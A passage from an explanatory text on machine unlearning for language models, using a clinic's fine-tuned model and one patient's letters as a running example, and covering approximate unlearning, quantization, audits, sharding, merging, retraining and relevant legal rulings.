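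Filters also tend to block too much or too little. In late 2024, ChatGPT stopped mid-answer whenever it was about to write "David Mayer", a name that many people share, and OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. A filter for the patient's name would miss an answer that described her by her job, village and rare disease. The clinic would also have to switch the filter off if she came back for treatment.

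### Raising the loss on the letters to forget

Approximate unlearning changes the weights without repeating the original training. The developer trains the model a little further, with the aim reversed for the letters it wants to remove. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, give the usual form, in which the software adjusts the weights θ to make this sum as small as possible:

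L_forget(θ) + α · L_retain(θ)

The first term falls as the model gets worse at predicting the patient's five letters. The second term rises if the model gets worse at predicting the other 9,995 letters, or a sample of them. The number α sets how much the second term counts.

The simplest version, gradient ascent, uses the ordinary training loss with a minus sign as the first term. The loss can always rise further, so the process has no natural stopping point, and the damage spreads to the model's other abilities. Zhang and colleagues cite a benchmark on which gradient ascent alone destroyed nearly all of a model's usefulness, while adding the second term limited the drop to 18%. A gentler version, negative preference optimization, treats the letters as examples of bad answers and pushes less hard as the model becomes less likely to produce them.

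The method can work on part of a document. In *Scrub It Out!*, Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied code-writing models that had memorized passwords and email addresses from their training data. Their software raised the loss only on the secrets, not on the surrounding code. On a model with 7 billion weights, this cut memorization of the targeted secrets by 93.89% and kept 99.00% of the model's performance. It took about 47 seconds per sample. At that rate, the clinic could process five letters in about four minutes.

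A more direct method is to edit the model's weights. In *Private Memorization Editing*, Ruzzetti, Xompero and colleagues (2025) treated certain matrices in each layer as a lookup table, in which a pattern in the input brings up stored content. They first found prompts that made a model output a real email address, phone number or web address from its training data. They then calculated a change to the matrices that makes the same prompts bring up a harmless placeholder. Some extraction attacks recovered nothing afterwards. But the method covers only secrets the developer has already found, and the extraction experiments showed that failing to find a secret is weak evidence that the model hasn't stored it.

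### What the usual tests measure

Zhang and colleagues used a standard set of four tests. The first gives the model the start of a text it was supposed to forget and compares its continuation with the real one. The second asks questions about the content. The third is a membership inference test, and the fourth checks whether the model still performs well on the material it was supposed to keep.

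For the membership test, the developer should aim for the score that a model never trained on the letters would get. If the model predicts the patient's letters much worse than a stranger's, that is also a sign that the patient's letters were once in the training data. Chu and colleagues similarly counted a secret as safe once the model's score on it was no higher than its average score on code it had never trained on.

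All four tests measure what the model outputs, but the patient wants to know what remains in the weights and whether somebody could extract it later.

### Compression that undid the unlearning

Many organisations compress a model so that it runs on cheaper machines. Quantization does this by rounding each weight to one of a small number of evenly spaced values. With N bits per weight, the spacing is the largest weight in the group divided by 2 to the power N − 1.

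Suppose a model's largest weight is 0.8. Compressing the weights to 4 bits rounds them to multiples of 0.8 ÷ 8 = 0.1. If unlearning has moved a weight from 0.52 to 0.53, both values round to 0.5, so compression erases the change. With 8 bits, the multiples are 0.00625 apart, and a change of this size usually survives.

Unlearning often changes a model's weights only slightly, because developers keep the adjustments small to protect the rest of the model. In 2024 experiments by Zhang and colleagues, models that had unlearned news articles or *Harry Potter* books, with a safeguard for their other abilities, kept 21% of the targeted knowledge on average. After the models were compressed to 4 bits, the average rose to 83%. In one case, the figure rose from 13% to about 89%.

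Suppressed records can return without anyone attacking the model. If the clinic ran an unlearning method and sent the partner the new weights, the partner's technicians might restore much of what the clinic had suppressed by compressing the weights to fit an older server.

Newer methods survive compression better. *KUDA* (2026) describes one where the removed information did not consistently return after compression to 8 or 4 bits, though 4-bit compression made the models somewhat less capable. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), a model's score on questions about the forgotten news articles rose from about 19 to 29 out of 100 after 4-bit compression, while its score on the forgotten books fell slightly. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) describes a method that looks for weight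 settings at which small changes of any kind make little difference, and reports that changing about 0.1% of the weights was enough. The 2024 failure is therefore no longer typical of the best methods, but a clinic that uses an older one should test the model both before and after compression.

### Audits of the model's internal states

Auditors can also look inside the model. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, fed texts to models that had gone through unlearning and trained a simple classifier on the hidden states. After every major unlearning method they tried, the classifier could tell the texts the models were supposed to have unlearned from other texts, even when the models passed the output tests. They also estimated how much of this information each model shared with its version from before unlearning, and found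 that models that shared more were easier to attack.

A classifier may also pick up differences in subject or style that any model would represent, so the clearest comparison is with a model that never trained on the forgotten texts. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Measure, Don't Optimize* for 398 public models that other researchers had produced with eight unlearning methods. Each model had learned facts about invented authors and then undergone unlearning for some of those authors.

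Song and colleagues asked questions that pointed to an author the models had been made to forget, without naming the author. When a model didn't give the name, they translated the hidden states of its middle layers into words and checked whether part of the name was among the ten likeliest. On their scale, 0 is the level of a model never trained on the author and 1 is the level before unlearning. The median score was 0.69, and 85% of the models had more internal access to the names than the model never trained on them.

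The researchers then fine-tuned a selection of the models on facts about some of the forgotten authors and asked about the others. Models with higher scores needed fewer training steps to recover. One method had a revival rate of 2.5% in one version and 80% in another, and a second method had rates of zero and 69.5%. So unlearning can last, but it is hard to tell whether it has from the name of the method.

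Two of their results limit what the patient could learn from such an audit. The score predicted how easily a model would recover deleted facts in general, but it was no better than chance at predicting which facts would come back. The clinic could therefore learn that its model was at risk, but it could not promise her that her own diagnosis was gone. The score is also a poor target for training. When the researchers trained models to lower it, the score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the revival rate rose from 28% to 39% because the training had hidden the knowledge from the audit.

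The audit is also hard to use in practice. Its baseline is a model trained without the forgotten data, and a clinic that had such a model could use it instead of the one being audited.

### Private data revived by later fine-tuning

The *Hubble* experiments found that texts a model processes early in training tend to fade as training continues. The clinic might therefore hope that another year of fine-tuning on new letters would remove the old ones.

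In *Sleeping Secrets* (October 2026), Li, Chen and colleagues tested that hope on six models with about 100 million to 4 billion weights. The models had learned people's email addresses from the archive of the energy company Enron. After the researchers trained them on unrelated Wikipedia text, the models gave fewer of the addresses when asked. A short round of fine-tuning on guesses that the models themselves had produced then raised the number of correct addresses by 6 to 21 out of 100, with the largest rise from 42 to 63.

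To check that this was revival and not new learning, the researchers applied the same adjustments to a matching model that had never trained on the 100 addresses. It got 13 right both before and after, presumably because some work addresses are easy to guess from a name. The effect also didn't depend on naming the people concerned, since the score still rose from 42 to about 57 when the guesses were all about other people.

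These addresses had faded through ordinary training, without any attempt to remove them. When the researchers used negative preference optimization to unlearn them, the later fine-tuning recovered almost nothing. It moved the score from 71.0 to 71.3 after moderate unlearning and left it at 32.0 after a stronger version. The moderate result is weak reassurance, since a model that still gives 71 addresses out of 100 has little left to recover. Recovery was also much weaker for random pairings with no pattern to exploit, so a patient number is probably safer from this kind of recovery than an email address.

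Song and colleagues did revive facts that a model had been made to unlearn, but they did it by fine-tuning on real facts about other people the model had been made to forget. A stranger would rarely have such facts, but the partner hospital might, because it has its own letters about patients who have been to both places. Fine-tuning the model on those letters is also the most natural thing for it to do.

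### Retraining one shard

The clinic can avoid the problem of hidden traces if it prepares before training. *Machine Unlearning* (2019) introduced SISA, a method that splits the training data into parts called shards and trains a separate model on each. The models never exchange information, so a letter can affect only the model trained on its shard.

With 20 equal shards, each of the clinic's models trains on 500 letters. To delete one letter, the clinic discards the model trained on that letter's shard and trains a new one on the remaining 499. The result is the same as if the letter had never been there, and it takes a twentieth of the work of a full retraining.

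But the patient has five letters. If the clinic assigned letters to shards at random, those five would probably be in four or five different shards, and the clinic would have to retrain on more than 2,000 letters. It should therefore put all of a patient's letters in the same shard, which brings the number of letters to retrain on back to 495.

Requests from different patients add up in the same way. For K scattered letters handled in one batch, the expected number to retrain on is

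N × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^K) − K

where N is the number of letters and S the number of shards. For the clinic, that gives:

| Letters to delete in one batch | Letters to retrain on, with 20 shards | Letters to retrain on, with one model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 499 | 9,999 |
| 5 | 2,257 | 9,995 |
| 20 | 6,395 | 9,980 |
| 60 | 9,479 | 9,940 |

The saving is almost gone at 60 letters, which matches the finding in *Machine Unlearning* that sharding stops helping once there are more than about three requests per shard.

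The developer can save more work by adding each shard's letters in slices and keeping a copy of the weights before each new slice. Retraining then starts from the last copy made before the deleted letter was added. This saves at most a third of the work on average, and the clinic has to delete every later copy because the letter influenced them.

### What sharding costs

A model trained on 500 letters has less to learn from than one trained on 10,000, and combining the models' answers recovers only part of the lost accuracy. In *Machine Unlearning*, accuracy on simple tasks, such as recognising handwritten digits, fell by more than 5 percentage points once there were more than 20 shards. On ImageNet, a hard image-recognition task, it fell by an average of 18.76 points from 76.15%. When the models started from one already trained on public data, accuracy fell by about 4 points with 10 shards.

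The clinic would also start from a public model, so the last figure is the closest to its situation. But that figure comes from a model that sorts pictures into categories, and a model that writes letters could do better or worse.

Writing a letter would also take about 20 times as much computation, because all 20 models would have to calculate the probability of each possible next token so that the software could average the results. *DP2Unlearning* (2025) lists these extra demands, along with the growing differences between the models, among the reasons that sharding suits language models badly. *SoK* (2026), a survey, describes a trade-off in which using more shards means each deletion takes less computation but leaves more models to train and maintain.

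Sharding may also weaken privacy for patients who never ask for deletion. In the *TRAP* experiments, models trained on smaller datasets memorized more. Averaging 20 models dilutes what any one has memorized, but someone with the weights can query each model separately.

### Merging and removable modules

Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, avoid storing many models. They fine-tune the same starting model separately on each client's data, then add the weight changes from every run together into one model. To remove a client, they repeat that client's run, which reproduces the same change, and subtract it.

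Simple merging works badly with many clients, so the method adds two steps. Before any training, the software picks a random direction, up or down, for each weight, and every client's run may move the weight only in that direction. The software also saves a small file for each client that marks the weights its run changed, and uses the file to adjust the merged model when that client returns. In tests that merged up to 2,500 models, accuracy was 5% to 80% higher than with simple merging, and deletion took up to 250 times less computation than with other merging methods.

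The design suits a clinic better if each "client" is a doctor rather than a patient, because a new patient would have no file. If 50 doctors had each written 200 letters, deleting the patient's letters would mean repeating the run for each doctor who had treated her.

Subtraction works only if the repeated run gives exactly the same numbers, so the clinic has to keep the same software, hardware and random settings. It also needs the letters to calculate what to subtract, so it has to keep them after the request arrives until the subtraction is finished.

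*FlexOlmo* (2025) extends the idea to organisations that can't pool their data. Each owner trains its own module on its own computers, and anyone running the combined model can leave a module out without further training. The clinic and its partner could build a shared model this way. But leaving out the clinic's module would remove all 10,000 letters at once, and the partner could still keep the module file.

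### Retraining from scratch

The strongest option is to delete the five letters and train a new model on the other 9,995. Developers of large models rarely consider this practical. Chu and colleagues cite an estimate that retraining would take one graphics processor 900 to 1,800 days, compared with about a minute and a half for approximate unlearning.

The clinic only has to repeat its own fine-tuning, which is a modest job for an adapter. Under the GDPR, it has a month to answer a request, or up to three in complex cases, so it could collect the month's requests and retrain once. For most clinics, retraining is better than any of the more sophisticated methods, which mainly help developers of very large models.

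Retraining also has to replace everything from the old run, including the adapter, its checkpoints, any compressed versions and the copy at the partner hospital.

### Three different aims

Even a model retrained entirely without the patient's record may reveal something about the patient. Bogen and colleagues argue that people use "unlearning" for two different goals, removing data from a model and suppressing what it outputs, and that neither is the same as meeting a legal duty.

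A model can still produce the information in a record after the record is removed. For example, a model that never trained on a particular phone number can produce it because it has learned what phone numbers look like. Bogen and colleagues also give a health example, in which a user types in a person's address and other public details, and the model infers that person's health from what it learned about similar people.

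Deciding what to remove is also hard. The patient's brother may have his own letter that lists her hereditary disease under family history. If the clinic searched for her record number, it would find her five letters but miss his. If it removed his letter too, it would lose material about a patient who had not asked for his records to be removed.

Suppression does not remove a record either, because the filtered information is still in the weights. Whether that matters legally depends on the rule. If a patient objects that the clinic had no right to train on her letters, a filter doesn't resolve her complaint. If the law requires the clinic to delete her data from the training set, the clinic probably has to retrain. But if she objects only that the tool revealed her abortion to a receptionist, a good filter might be enough.

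The best defense of suppression is that the law often requires reasonable measures rather than perfection. Bogen and colleagues accept much of this. They expect judges and regulators to consider whether a developer made a proper effort, and they cite a 2019 ruling on the right to be forgotten by the EU's Court of Justice. The court required Google to remove links from the European versions of its search engine and to take measures that would at least seriously discourage European users from finding them elsewhere. It did not require Google to delete the underlying information.

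That precedent helps a company that runs a public chatbot more than it helps the clinic. Google had not written the pages it linked to, and people could still find them by other routes. The clinic chose to put the letters into the model and can afford to retrain it, so a regulator could fairly ask why it used only a filter. The argument for suppression is strongest where retraining would cost millions and the company keeps the weights to itself. It is weakest once someone else has the weights, because they can leave the filter out.

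### Orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has gone further than asking for filters and required companies to destroy algorithms. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had collected Facebook users' data by deception, to destroy the data and any algorithms derived from them. In 2021 the photo-storage company Everalbum agreed to delete the facial recognition models it had developed with its users' pictures. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms built on data that one of its apps had collected from children without their parents' consent. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a similar term in 2023, after using facial recognition on its customers.

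Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement. The FTC did not have to prove that any of these models had memorized a particular person's data, because it treated the models as the proceeds of unlawful collection. None of the four cases involved a large language model or began with one person's deletion request. They are a warning for a clinic that had no right to train on its letters. The risk is much lower for a clinic that trained lawfully and later receives a deletion request.

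European regulators can also order the deletion of a model, as the EDPB's opinion confirms. Some of their best-known erasure orders concern Clearview AI, an American company that collects photographs of faces from the internet. In 2022 the Italian, Greek and French regulators ordered it to delete its data on people in their countries, including the lists of numbers that its software calculates from each face. Those numbers are as unreadable as a model's weights, but each list comes from one person's face, so the company can delete one list and leave the rest.

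Italy's regulator temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023. One of its conditions for lifting the block was that people could have false information about them corrected or, if that was technically impossible, erased. OpenAI replied that it could not yet correct such errors, but it offered a way to request erasure. The regulator let the service resume without requiring OpenAI to retrain the model.

### Copies the clinic cannot recall

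If the clinic pastes a letter into a hosted model, the provider can delete the log entry, and no copy is left after the retention period unless a court has ordered the provider to keep it. If the clinic fine-tunes a model and keeps the weights, it can honour the patient's request by retraining without the letter, at a cost it can work out in advance. Once a partner has the weights, the clinic can send a new version but can't check that the partner has deleted the old one or any models fine-tuned from it. If the clinic published the weights, it wouldn't know whom to ask to delete them.

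Most statutory definitions of disclosure don't account for this difference, since a disclosure is complete as soon as the recipient has access. But it matters a great deal to the patient. Even if two acts give an outsider the same chance of reading her diagnosis today, the one the clinic can't reverse is the more serious form of sharing, and the clinic needs a better reason for it.

The clinic therefore has to plan for deletion before it hands over any weights. Its contract can require the partner to install each retrained version within a fixed time, destroy the earlier one and everything built on it, and tell the clinic who else has a copy. If the partner only needs to draft letters, the clinic can keep the model on its own server and let the partner send queries to it, so that the clinic has only one model to replace when a patient asks for deletion.
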